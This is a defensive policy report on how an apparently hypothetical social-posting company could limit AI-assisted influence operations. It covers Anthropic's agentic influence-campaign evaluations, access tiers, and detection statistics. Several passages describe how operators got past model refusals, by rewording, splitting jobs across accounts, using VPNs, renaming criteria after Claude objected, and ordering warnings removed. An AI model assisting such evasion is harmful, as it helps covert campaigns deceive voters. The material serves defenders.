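Before releasing Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, Anthropic tested for the first time whether a model could run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. The model worked with imitation social media tools in a closed environment, where it faced simulated moderation and opposition. One scenario was an astroturfing campaign to discourage people from voting for a particular candidate. In the other, the model had to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them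 with messages suited to each culture.

Anthropic ran each test on two versions of the model: the ordinary version and a "helpful-only" version with reduced safety training, which shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* reports that the helpful-only version of Mythos Preview met an average of 59.5% of 70 success criteria in the voter-suppression scenario and 42.1% in the polarisation scenario. The ordinary version refused both jobs from the start and completed almost nothing.

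Anthropic changed the method with Opus 5 in July. The model now runs a campaign over several simulated weeks. It opens or acquires accounts, posts, and tracks its own results, while the environment bans accounts and limits how fast it can act. The three difficulty levels vary the number of personas, the platforms and the length of the campaign. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each level and reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level. Scores from the old and new methods can't be compared directly.

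| Helpful-only model | Method | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Share of 70 criteria | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Share of 70 criteria | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Mythos Preview | Share of 70 criteria | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | Points out of 32 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Mythos 5 | Points out of 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | Points out of 32 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 (same model as Fable 5.1) | Points out of 32 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

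Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum in both scenarios. Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 but more capable than Opus 5. In the spring, Anthropic still thought its models would need substantial human direction. By September, the scores had reached the range it associates with Tier 2, its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation end to end with less than 10% human oversight. It can also build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

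Anthropic nevertheless classed the result as inconclusive. Mythos 5.1 had scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate models around the threshold. Claude also simulated the people it was trying to influence, and their responses are weak evidence of how real people would respond. These are fair objections to calling the model Tier 2, but much weaker reasons for reassurance, because a test that is too easy can't show that a model falls below the threshold either. Most known operations have had small real audiences, which suggests that reaching and persuading people is still the hard part, while the scores suggest that running the accounts has become much easier.

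The scores for Mythos 5.1 are already a version behind. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced two stronger models on 9 November. The contents list of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), includes malicious influence campaigns among the card's subjects. Postwright should look up the campaign results for whichever model it uses rather than assume that September's figures still apply.

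Postwright's customers can't get the helpful-only versions. In September, as in the spring, the fully trained models refused the campaign jobs, which Anthropic calls clear violations of its policy. The instructions told the model outright to suppress votes or inflame divisions, so the near-zero completion rate shows how it responds to someone who announces a covert campaign. It doesn't show what the model would do if a person planned the campaign and gave it one ordinary-looking piece at a time.

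### What happened after real refusals

The best-documented case of a model refusing to help a real influence operation is from mid-October 2025, when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, shortly before she became Japan's prime minister. The user wanted to do this partly by stirring up anger over American tariffs on Japanese goods. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign went ahead without its help.

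According to OpenAI, the user's reports described a wider effort, called "cyber special operations", that involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts and largely targeted critics of the Chinese government, including dissidents abroad. In one case, operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in America. An organisation of that size has its own planners, so one refusal was unlikely to stop it, but the refused request gave OpenAI a record of what the user intended. Without that record, the user's later request to polish a status report would have been easier to mistake for ordinary office work.

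The tariff theme also shows that a refusal at the planning stage can do little to prevent the steps that follow. Someone who already had the plan could ask any writing tool for a short complaint about the price of exports that doesn't mention Takaichi.

Operators in other published cases reworded requests after a refusal or split a job into smaller ones. The people behind the Malaysian platform, for instance, settled for milder wording and kept building. A multi-turn test can catch some of this if all the pieces arrive in one conversation, but not if the operator spreads them over several conversations, accounts or companies, because no single model call then contains enough of the job to prompt a refusal.

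Anthropic found that the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The Fable or Mythos class was used in only one case, which involved illicit copying of a model's abilities. Models from the Sonnet and Opus families scored 99.8% and 100% on the election test in April. The misuse doesn't contradict those scores, because the test measured how the models handled requests that broke the rules, while much of the real operations' work was translating, rewriting and coding. The disrupted cases were also selected, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

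Refusal therefore works best against people who state a harmful aim, and it probably deters careless or inexperienced people more than it deters state agencies. It does very little to prevent misuse when customers request routine tasks without saying what they are for. Making the model more suspicious would not help much, because the forty wordings in the third column of Postwright's test would be the same whether a legitimate customer or an influence operation asked for them.

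Anthropic observed that Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier than previous models did, for instance with a question about what an item is for before it starts work. Postwright could get much of the same benefit by requiring every brief for a political post to answer "Who will publish this, and under what name?" A candidate would answer in a few seconds, while someone running an influence operation would have to lie. The lie would usually be enough to get the post written, but Postwright would then have a written statement to compare with the accounts connected to its scheduler.

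## Decide who gets access to which features

Unlike refusals, which depend on what a customer writes, access controls depend on what the customer can prove before Postwright unlocks a feature. Some controls don't inconvenience honest people, such as blocking connections from a country where the company has no customers. Others require customers to send documents or talk to a member of staff. Each control establishes something quite narrow, and a team that forgets this can wrongly assume that a verified customer is honest.

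### Checks that most customers barely notice

A country block checks where a connection appears to come from, which may not be where the person is. Claude is unavailable in Iran, yet Anthropic removed accounts that belonged to people at three Iranian state-aligned propaganda institutions. They had got around the block by registering through VPNs, which route traffic through another country, and verifying the accounts with foreign phone numbers. They then repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation. The block probably did keep out many ordinary Iranians, including critics of those institutions.

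Phone and payment checks establish that someone controls a working number or card, but not who is paying that person or why. When ElevenLabs limited its voice-cloning tool to paying users early on, it acknowledged in a statement quoted by TweakTown that "payment details won't always prevent abuse". Charging still puts some people off, as Indian fact-checkers noticed with the company's $1 monthly fee.

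A rate limit caps what one account can produce. Postwright's 40,000 accounts average 30 posts a month each, so a limit of 300 a month for new accounts wouldn't affect most of them. But it also wouldn't have hindered the operator whom Anthropic found in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, and labelled GTG-54006. This person, apparently working alone, produced fake Bengali-language news supporting the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The stories were meant for rural supporters with limited literacy, who would see them in livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

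The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around limits and avoid detection. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 invented stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 114 items per account over the whole operation. At Postwright, 29 accounts could order 8,700 texts a month without any reaching the limit. A rate limit is useful only if the company can tell that such accounts belong to the same operator.

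### Identity and business checks

An identity check, usually a photo of an official document and a live picture of the applicant's face, makes it harder for one person to pose as 29 customers. It shows that the document looks genuine and the face matches, but it doesn't show what the applicant plans to do. An operation with money can also pay other people to sign up, and stolen identities are plentiful. One group of criminals in Anthropic's report took hundreds of thousands of national identifiers from a single technology provider.

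Business verification requires a registration number, a tax record or a bank account in the company's name. It establishes that the business exists and, if done well, that the applicant works for it, though this second check is easy to neglect. The operation that Anthropic linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates created a front organisation by copying the identity of a real Swiss one, so a reviewer who looked up the name would have found a genuine entry. Postwright should contact organisations using details it finds independently, not those on the application.

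A registered agency, such as the French one behind the 70 invented newsrooms, can pass every check described so far, so Postwright also needs to check an agency's clients. Its policy already requires agencies to name their public affairs clients, and Postwright can ask those clients to confirm that they work with the agency.

All these checks also fail if somebody else takes over the account. Anthropic describes break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole a company's AI keys, the codes its software sends to prove who is making a request, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Another operator in the same collective downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials developers had left in the code.

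These were hacking cases, but the same theft would work for an influence operation. The requests would appear under the customer's name and be billed to the customer, so a reviewer could accuse the victim. Strict verification makes a stolen account more valuable, because a verified account has access to more features. Postwright can reduce the damage by issuing keys that expire, work only from the agency's servers and have a spending limit. It can also ask users to sign in again before they connect a new social account.

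### Consent for a face or voice

In an avatar video, the customer uses another person's face or voice. A consent check establishes that this person agreed to that use, but not that they agreed to the message. Actors who worked for Synthesia had their likenesses used for messages they hadn't agreed to.

Synthesia is a London company that sells AI-generated video presenters to businesses, mainly for training and marketing. In late 2022 the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage promoted two videos from an invented news outlet called Wolf News. One attacked the US government's record on gun violence, and the other stressed the importance of US-China cooperation. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* traced the newsreaders to Synthesia's catalogue and found that one of them had also advertised freight-broking services. Subscriptions started at $30 a month, and Synthesia's website already said that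 it screened all content and didn't tolerate political material. The scripts were full of grammatical mistakes, and none of the Spamouflage videos that Graphika identified got more than 300 views.

More cases followed within weeks. Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) described an avatar presenter who disputed reports that Venezuela was in ruins. Venezuelan state television showed the clip, which came from the fictitious "House of News". Other avatars appeared in political videos aimed at Burkina Faso. According to a VICE World News article in the AI Incident Database, Synthesia banned the customer after those videos emerged. One of the same avatars had appeared in a company video claiming its moderators made it "impossible to spread misinformation".

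Connor Yeates, a British actor, licensed his face to Synthesia for three years for $5,240. He later learned that it had been used in a video promoting Burkina Faso's president, Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in a coup. The video broke Synthesia's rules, even though Yeates had given valid consent for his likeness. Landymore's *Actors Horrified as They Learn What Selling Their Faces as AI Actually Means* quotes the company's explanation that its enforcement had a gap for content that was accurate but polarising.

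Synthesia told Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, that it intended to add know-your-customer checks as it grew. By July 2024 it allowed news content only from news organisations with enterprise subscriptions, as GZERO Media (2024) reported, and checked that the person filmed for an avatar was the person named. That October, *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia* (Voica, 2024) announced that only verified enterprise customers could make political videos, and that they had to use a custom avatar modelled on a real user who had consented. The account check would establish which organisation was responsible, and the avatar would help viewers see who was speaking.

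Synthesia still checks the account type but has relaxed its rule about avatars. Diaz-Gomes writes in *Political Content* that campaign videos, political opinions and even notices of an election date still require an enterprise plan, but that the avatar may now be "synthetic", with no real person behind it. *Media Reporting (News)*, also by Diaz-Gomes, gives the same options for current events, where Synthesia previously accepted only avatars of real people.

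Synthesia's *Synthetic Avatars* offers to create such a presenter within seven days from a brief that specifies age, gender, ethnicity and clothes. The page advertises "light-touch moderation" and no need for likeness agreements, and tells customers not to present the avatar as a real person. The product is sensible for a company that wants a consistent face in its training videos, but it removes half of the 2024 safeguard, because there is nobody to ask for consent and the face no longer identifies anyone. For political videos, the remaining safeguards are the enterprise check and Synthesia's review of the script.

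Voica (2026), in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*, acknowledges that Synthesia now relies more on outside companies to block copies of real people, because those companies' image models generate some of the new faces. Users of Synthesia's free plan can build an avatar from a typed description without giving a credit card. They aren't allowed to make campaign videos with it, but Synthesia can enforce that rule only if its software detects that a script is political.

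Stock avatars, many of which show paid actors, have stricter rules. Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans them from news broadcasts, political campaigns and paid social media adverts unless the company agrees in writing. The policy's clause on misleading impersonation covers only content made on non-enterprise plans, although other clauses prohibit disinformation campaigns and false information about a message's source on every plan. Postwright shouldn't copy the enterprise exception, because a verified customer can also mislead people.

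ElevenLabs gives more weight to whose voice a customer wants to clone. In January 2024 it banned the account behind a fake recording of President Biden (Fortune, 2024), but only after the audio had spread. GZERO Media attributed the recording to a political ally of Biden's Democratic challenger Dean Phillips. In February, ElevenLabs introduced its list of candidates whose voices it blocks. The company now says it vets customers at sign-up, blocks clones of celebrities and other high-risk voices, and requires technical verification for its professional cloning tool. That verification protects the person whose voice a customer copies, but it doesn't protect the people who hear the result.

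ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), updated on 9 October, also applies to people who use its technology through a reseller or another company's product. If Postwright bought its voices from ElevenLabs, its customers would have to follow those rules as well as Postwright's own.

### Review before unlocking a feature

In the most demanding control, a person at Postwright reads the customer's application for bulk or agent features and asks which accounts the customer will use and in whose name. The answers give staff a record to compare with the customer's later conduct. The reviewer can establish that the customer has a coherent explanation, but not that it is true. The Malaysian election platform, for example, presented itself as a defensive tool against disinformation, which would have been a very convincing explanation on an application.

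Review also takes time, so it makes sense for a feature that few customers want. If one application takes half an hour, reviewing the 300 accounts in the agent trial would take 150 hours. Reviewing all 40,000 customers would take 20,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 12 people, and tired reviewers would approve nearly everything.

### The price of 29 new accounts

Suppose Postwright bans an operation that has 29 accounts, as many as the Bangladeshi operator used, and the operation replaces them all. If each new account costs $50 in phone numbers, cards and subscriptions, the replacements cost $1,450. If stricter checks raise the price to $500 per account, they cost $14,500. Both prices are invented, but an increase of that size would matter more to an operation with little money than to a well-funded one.

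| | $50 per account | $500 per account |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 29 accounts once | $1,450 | $14,500 |
| Share of a $600,000 budget | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Replace them every month for a year | $17,400 | $174,000 |
| Share of a $600,000 budget | 2.9% | 29% |

A campaign with $600,000, the budget in the Fish Food case, could easily afford one replacement at either price. For a lone operator in rural Bangladesh, $14,500 is several years' average income, so the higher price would probably end the operation or lead the operator to switch to another product.

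If bans forced the richer campaign to replace its accounts every month at $500 each, it would spend nearly a third of its budget on them. Expensive accounts and quick detection are therefore much more effective together than either is alone. The calculation assumes that an operation needs many accounts, but the French agency ran all its newsrooms from one, so the stricter checks would have added $450 to its costs.

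Postwright shouldn't try to reach $500 by charging everyone more. An extra $450 for each of its 40,000 accounts would cost customers $18 million, and honest customers would pay nearly all of it. A good check is easy for honest customers to pass. A bakery, for example, already has a registration number, whereas someone running an influence operation has to buy, borrow or invent one.

### Can operators simply go elsewhere?

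In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) argues that defenders should shift their focus from access to models to detecting coordinated campaigns. He gave eight political personas, such as an aggressive and sarcastic far-right commenter, to four small models, including open-weight versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Each model replied as each persona to 180 real Reddit discussions, once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. Another locally run copy of Qwen scored the 11,520 replies for style, tone and political stance.

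The description of the persona mattered more than which model played it. Personas also expressed their ideology more strongly, and produced more extreme content, when they had to argue with someone. The experiments show that an operator can get something like Postwright's consistent voices for free, but they can't show whether real readers would believe the personas, because Olejnik used no human raters and didn't measure persuasion. In *AI Propaganda Factories* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, he says he ran the tests on a laptop, "albeit powerful one".

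He also thinks hosted models are badly suited to covert work, because the provider can detect an operation, shut it down and publish what it found. If he is right, serious operators will seldom appear in threat reports. The Chinese "cyber special operations", which run their models locally, fit his argument well.

But many operators still choose hosted tools. Olejnik wrote in 2025 that nobody had confirmed a significant state operation using a hosted model. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers Iranian state-aligned institutions, an operation it ties to Emirati officials, and staff of Russian state media. Threat reports show that the move to local models is far from complete, even among groups with state backing, but they don't refute Olejnik's prediction because they can't show how many others have moved.

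The Bangladeshi operator could have downloaded a model too, but chose to manage 29 accounts instead. Perhaps Claude wrote better Bengali, or a computer that could run a decent model cost more than the accounts did. Either way, the operator accepted some trouble for the sake of convenience, and friction can deter people who value convenience. Friction may also send them to a less careful competitor. Voica (2026), in *Why we're partnering with Cinder*, says that when the Belgian broadcaster RTBF tested AI video tools, Synthesia blocked political propaganda and several others produced it. Synthesia is describing its own success, but this is also evidence that a determined customer could have used another company's tool.

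Access checks are therefore worth having if they stop poorly funded or impatient operators without much burdening everyone else. They offer little assurance against a state agency, and Postwright would be wrong to demand passports from every small business in the hope of stopping one.

### Withholding the ready-made parts

Researchers who build persuasive systems also have to decide what to give people. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026) describes software that writes replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. Eighteen AI agents that imitate real pro-Russian users of X criticise each draft, and the system revises its instructions for writing replies for up to 25 rounds. Two human judges preferred the refined replies to unrefined ones in more than 80% of comparisons.

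The researchers acknowledge that the same method could improve propaganda. They think the added risk comes more from convenience than from any new ability, because the system offers an easy substitute for testing messages on an audience. So they published their code and experiment prompts, but held back the refined prompts, the full list of rhetorical techniques and the material behind the imitated users. A skilled team could rebuild these parts with time and some knowledge of the subject, but those requirements would be an obstacle for a lone operator.

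In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) present DeepDebater, which researches and delivers both sides of a formal debate. They released all the code and encouraged readers to run it at home. Openness lets other researchers check the work, and a system built for the rigid format of American school debates is less directly useful to a propagandist. But DeepDebater also turns its speeches into talking-head videos, so people can make their own substitutes for avatar newsreaders too.

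Postwright sells convenience. It makes sense to restrict access to the combination of stored voices, many social accounts and an agent that can run them, rather than to any single writing tool.

### What the checks cost honest customers

Identity checks are most dangerous for people who have good reason to hide. Since January 2023, China has required companies that offer deepfake services to collect their users' real identities (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). Such a rule can identify dissidents to the authorities as well as expose propagandists. Anthropic's report also describes state-aligned groups surveilling Hong Kong democrats, Tibetans and Iranian opposition figures. In one case, Iranian actors built a browser extension that harvested people's identities from social networks. A marketing company's copies of activists' passports would be an obvious target for theft, so Postwright should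 record that someone passed a check without keeping the document.

Under Synthesia's rules, a small neighbourhood charity needs an enterprise plan and a custom avatar to make a video telling people when the election is and how to register. The rule is easy to enforce because reviewers don't have to decide which election messages are harmless. But it puts the same restrictions on useful civic information as on campaign adverts, and the groups with the least money are the least likely to be able to meet them.

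Some people and groups have no documents to show. A refugee may have lost hers, and an informal tenants' group has no registration number. If one in ten of Postwright's 6,500 charities and community groups is unregistered, compulsory business verification would exclude 650 of them. It could still let through some of the eight influence operations in the middle estimate.

Moderation mistakes add to the burden. In 2025, Synthesia closed 787 accounts for repeated violations and handled 12,450 appeals against moderation decisions, of which it reversed about 31%, or nearly 3,900. The 31% isn't the error rate for all moderation decisions, because few people appeal when they know they broke a rule, and some wronged customers leave instead of appealing. Voica concedes that the strict early filters blocked legitimate videos. Customers can now edit and resubmit a rejected video instead of losing access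 to it. This is much fairer, but it also helps people find wording that will pass moderation.

### Access tiers for Postwright

Postwright bases its access tiers on the features table, with the strictest checks for high-severity features that few customers depend on. The numerical limits are starting points for the team to adjust.

| Tier | What it unlocks | What the customer shows | Route for people who can't |
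|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Rewriting, translation, audience segments, 50 variants per brief, one brand voice, one account per network; 300 texts a month at first | A working email address and a payment method | A library or established charity sponsors the account |
| Several accounts | Up to five accounts on one network, more voices, a higher monthly limit | Control of each account, and a statement of whom it represents | A short call with staff replaces any missing paperwork |
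| Agency | API and scheduling for many clients | Business verification, plus confirmation from each client | An umbrella organisation vouches for an unregistered group |
| Face and voice | Avatar video and cloned voice | A live consent recording from the person copied, and an identity check on the account holder | Stock presenters, with the customer's name on screen |
| Agent | Automatic posts and replies on one named account | Everything in "Several accounts", plus review by staff | The customer approves each reply before it goes out |

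Political customers get the same access tiers as all other customers. A campaign that speaks under its own name needs no extra check to write 40 posts, and a charity can announce a polling date on the basic tier. Customers who need a pseudonym can also use the basic tier without submitting identity documents. If they need features beyond that tier, a senior staff member can approve an exception under the policy's clause on people in danger.

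The most important boundary in the table is between one account per network and several. An operator with 29 basic accounts could still pass as 29 customers, but would have to run them separately, without a single scheduler. An agency with 30 real clients can have that scheduler once the clients confirm. Asking for confirmation will annoy some agencies, and a dishonest agency could have friends pose as clients. Postwright should focus its checks on clients with a stake in public affairs and accept a simple email from others, such as a florist.

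The policy's clause on invented people also applies to avatars. A stock or synthetic presenter can announce a bakery's opening hours, but can't appear as a resident, doctor or journalist giving an opinion on a public issue. For a political message, the customer can film a real spokesperson or show the organisation's name on screen throughout.

Staff should approve the agent for a particular account and purpose, and review that approval if either changes. For the first month, the agent should only draft replies for the customer to approve. A café owner can check a day's replies quickly, but someone running a hundred fake personas would have to read every conversation those personas are in.

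## Tell misuse from ordinary use in the product's own records

Once a customer has access, Postwright has to judge them mainly by the record of their briefs, posts and connected accounts. The briefs alone can reveal little. The Kenyan operator in Anthropic's September 2026 report, for example, used the same template word for word for both politics and retail.

The political work included the batches of 50 tweets about the energy minister and claims that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The retail work included turning a promotional broadcast into tweets that read like ordinary conversation, with a link in every fifth one.

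| | Retail brands | Politics | Visible in the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Shared | Shared | Yes, and identical |
| Tone | Like unprompted tweets | Like spontaneous public comment | Yes, and very similar |
| Subject | Products and offers | Electricity prices, the opposition | Yes |
| Who wanted the posts | Retail brands | Unknown, though the posts suited the ruling coalition | No |
| Who published them | Anthropic doesn't say | Fake accounts and local influencers | No |
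| Could readers find the sponsor? | Depends on who published them | No | No |

The only clear difference between the requests is their subject, which is a poor test of misuse. The minister's press office could order 50 posts about electricity prices and publish them under its own name. The retail work may not have been honest either. If influencers posted the promotions without saying they were paid, the campaign would break Postwright's rule against making one source look like many. A shop could post the same tweets from its own account without misleading anyone.

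The operator's instruction to make the political posts look spontaneous was a clue, but Anthropic began investigating only after a tip from OpenAI.

### True posts about a real grievance

Fact-checking would not have exposed the Data Center Bandwagon campaign about electricity bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a power grid operator's capacity auctions, in which power plants bid to be available when demand is highest, and took their information from a legitimate regional newspaper. A fact-checker could have disputed how much data centres add to a bill, but would not have found an invented event.

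Other evidence exposed the operators. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for English comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. They used VPNs because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China. They used the same group of accounts to request insults aimed at a Chinese dissident, which the model refused to write, and code to automate logins on several social networks. They also uploaded work reports about building credible accounts that platforms wouldn't detect. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

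These are mostly account-level signals, meaning evidence from an account's conduct over time or its links to other accounts. Writing a brief in Chinese and asking for a post in English is weak evidence of misuse, because a Chinese-speaking restaurant owner in Ohio might do the same, and Postwright sells translation for such customers. Uploading a report on how to keep Facebook from noticing that a group of accounts is connected is much stronger evidence, because very few ordinary customers would do it.

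### Why most alarms are false

If misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier (an automated system that sorts accounts into permitted and suspicious) will mostly flag honest customers. Suppose influence operations control 200 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts, so the base rate, or share of accounts that are misused, is 0.02%. A classifier that detects 90% of the misused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 180 misused accounts and 9,998 honest ones.

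It therefore catches 180 of the 200. But it also wrongly flags 1% of the remaining 999,800 accounts, which is 9,998, so only 180 of its 10,178 flags are correct. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 1.8%.

The provider then adds an account-level signal that detects 50% of misused accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest ones. It keeps only accounts that both systems flag. If their errors are independent, the results are:

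| | Misused accounts | Honest accounts | Share that are misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 200 | 999,800 | 0.02% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 180 | 9,998 | 1.8% |
| Flagged by both | 90 | about 50 | 64% |

Reviewers now have 140 accounts to examine instead of 10,178, and most of the 140 are real cases of misuse. But the provider now detects half as many misused accounts as before, and misses 110 instead of 20.

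The result depends heavily on the classifier and the account-level signal making independent errors. The honest accounts that the classifier flags might be mostly marketing agencies, which could easily trigger the account-level signal too. If that signal wrongly flags 10% of them rather than 0.5%, about 1,000 honest accounts remain and precision falls to 8%. The team should therefore measure the signal's false positives among accounts the classifier has already flagged, not among customers in general.

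Detection rates are harder to measure. Reviewers can count the wrong flags by examining the flagged accounts, but nobody has a list of the operations that went unnoticed. Testing a classifier on past cases shows only how well it finds the kind of operation the company already catches. Reviewing a random sample of the accounts that the classifier flagged but the second signal didn't would help a little. In the example, the 90 discarded cases are among about 10,000 such accounts, so a sample of 500 would contain four or five.

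Postwright's middle estimate of eight operations among 40,000 accounts gives the same base rate, if each operation has one account. The classifier alone would find about seven of them and wrongly flag 400 honest customers. At half an hour each, one person could review all the flagged accounts in about 200 hours, which is a lot of work but possible for a year's checks. Precision of 1.8% can justify a closer look or a polite question, but it cannot justify closing accounts automatically.

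### Honest marketers leave the same traces

Converting the percentages into odds makes it easier to compare signals. The provider starts with one misused account for every 4,999 honest ones. Each independent signal multiplies those odds by its detection rate divided by its false positive rate. The classifier's rates of 90% and 1% give a factor of 90, which raises the odds of misuse to about 1 to 56. The account-level signal's rates of 50% and 0.5% give a factor of 100, which raises the odds to about 1.8 to 1.

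Many of the traces in threat reports would have much smaller factors. If 60% of operators and 20% of honest customers order posts in fixed batches, the factor is only three, which moves the odds from 1 in 5,000 to roughly 1 in 1,700. Combining several weak signals would help if they were independent, but marketing habits tend to occur together. An agency that orders in batches probably also keeps style files and writes for several clients.

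Anthropic found operators who reused instruction files almost verbatim across hundreds of sessions. The files contained lists of banned words and approved sources, and instructions for Claude to remove the signs of automated writing. A florist's brand voice file looks much the same, apart from some of the content. Plenty of honest businesses want their posts to sound human because customers dislike text that sounds like a machine. Detectors of machine-written text can't help Postwright tell misuse from ordinary use, since its honest customers pay for machine-written text too.

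| Trace in the record | Honest explanation | Use in a known operation | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed batches of posts | Testing which wording works | The Kenyan batches of 50 | The accounts that publish them |
| Standing instructions | Keeping one style across staff | The MEK-linked group's shared memory files | Whether the file describes the customer or an invented citizen |
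| Requests to sound human | Readers dislike stiff writing | Radio Lengo Songo's seemingly local scripts | Whether the request also hides who is speaking |
| Prompts and posts in different languages | A shop owner writing in a second language | Data Center Bandwagon | Whether the writer claims to be someone else |
| Connection through a VPN | Travel, privacy or a company network | Data Center Bandwagon | Little, without other evidence |

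The content of standing instructions can be much more revealing than their existence. The Emirati operator's file described "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation" to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, and named senior officials as the work's intended recipients. The operator also required that two speeches for the UN Human Rights Council not mention the United Arab Emirates. A business might have many reasons to keep a client's name out of a post, but it is hard to think of an innocent one when the client is a government and the speaker is a supposedly independent human rights witness.

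Postwright's strongest sign of misuse is probably a contradiction between two of its own records. If a customer states that the food bank will publish a post under its own name, but the scheduler sends it to 12 accounts with unrelated personal names, the statement is false or badly out of date. Postwright can detect this without judging the customer's politics or prose. Volunteers might have agreed to share the food bank's appeal, so staff should still ask before they accuse anyone.

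### Checks on single requests and conversations

A live classifier examines a request or an answer before or during delivery. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run at once. Each is a version of Claude prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation. If a classifier flags possible spam, for example, the system can add instructions that change how Claude responds. In narrow cases, it can stop the response.

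The main advantage of live checks is speed, because a later review can't take back text the customer already has. But a live classifier has to be cheap enough to run on every request, and it can only assess the material it is given. Like a refusal, it would miss an ordinary-looking request for forty wordings of a message.

Small error rates also add up. If a check wrongly flags 1% of posts and a customer makes 30 posts a month, the chance of at least one false flag that month is 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰), assuming independent errors. Postwright would flag more than 10,000 honest accounts every month. Staff should therefore ignore most isolated flags and look for repeated ones.

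In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) examined the errors of Anthropic's classifiers. They had a model rate conversations from 1 to 5 for concerning behaviour, grouped similar conversations and compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups. The classifiers wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and advice on CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. They often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for it to be translated. Postwright handles 25 languages, so it should check for the same weakness.

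The comparison treated the model's rating as correct, so some of the classifiers' apparent errors may have been mistakes in the rating. The classifiers are also two years old. But the method is inexpensive and still useful, because it shows which types of honest work a company is wrongly flagging.

Conversations also record the order of events. In one of the Russian state-media cases, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user then told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. The final article alone wouldn't show that the user had been warned. At Radio Lengo Songo, Claude objected to the political weighting in a staff scoring system, so the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. Someone who saw only the renamed criteria might take them for ordinary performance management.

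Postwright has to reconstruct such sequences because each model call starts without a record of earlier ones. It can give every brief a project number and store refusals, edits and resubmissions under it. Rewording a refused brief doesn't prove bad faith, since a nurse whose vaccination advice was wrongly refused would do the same. Postwright needs to check whether the new version changes the purpose or only how the customer describes it.

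### An account's history

Reading a month of an agency's work would take a person days. Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation uses a language model to do the reading in two stages. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues built it when Claude gained the ability to operate a computer, and they describe it in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, a business that cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and a classifier that scored each click separately could not distinguish the two.

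1. The model summarises each interaction. It compresses up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and any images into a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user apparently wanted, any real-world outcome, and details such as the language.
2. The model reads hundreds of those summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It lists the types of use and possible harms, and cites representative interactions.
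3. It places the account in a harm tier, using written definitions and examples. The tier determines which reports go to a human reviewer.
4. The reviewer reads the report. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The random sample matters because a model can selectively cite evidence for a mistaken conclusion. The model also has instructions to flag obviously harmful activity that its list doesn't explicitly cover, which led it to flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

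Anthropic's staff rated 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. The overall reports on each account were harder to assess because they involve more inference. Sumers and colleagues call these reports highly reliable but give no figure. The worst real misuse they found was a limited amount of advertising spam. These results are good evidence that a model can summarise a session but weak evidence that it can identify a covert political campaign. By August 2025, however, Anthropic was saying that the technique helped it spot automated influence operations, among other things.

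Summarising a whole account should help most in cases like the French agency. One account produced thousands of articles, and almost any of them could have come from a real newsroom. A summary could show that the customer wrote the same story from opposite political positions, for dozens of outlets with separate invented reporters. It would be less useful against someone who ran a small campaign from a new account each week, because each account would have very little history.

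The summaries could also repeat a customer's deception. If every brief describes a propaganda job as "community outreach", the model may describe it that way too. Postwright should therefore give the model facts the customer didn't write, especially the number and names of connected accounts, and ask it to report any conflicts with the briefs.

### Groups of linked accounts

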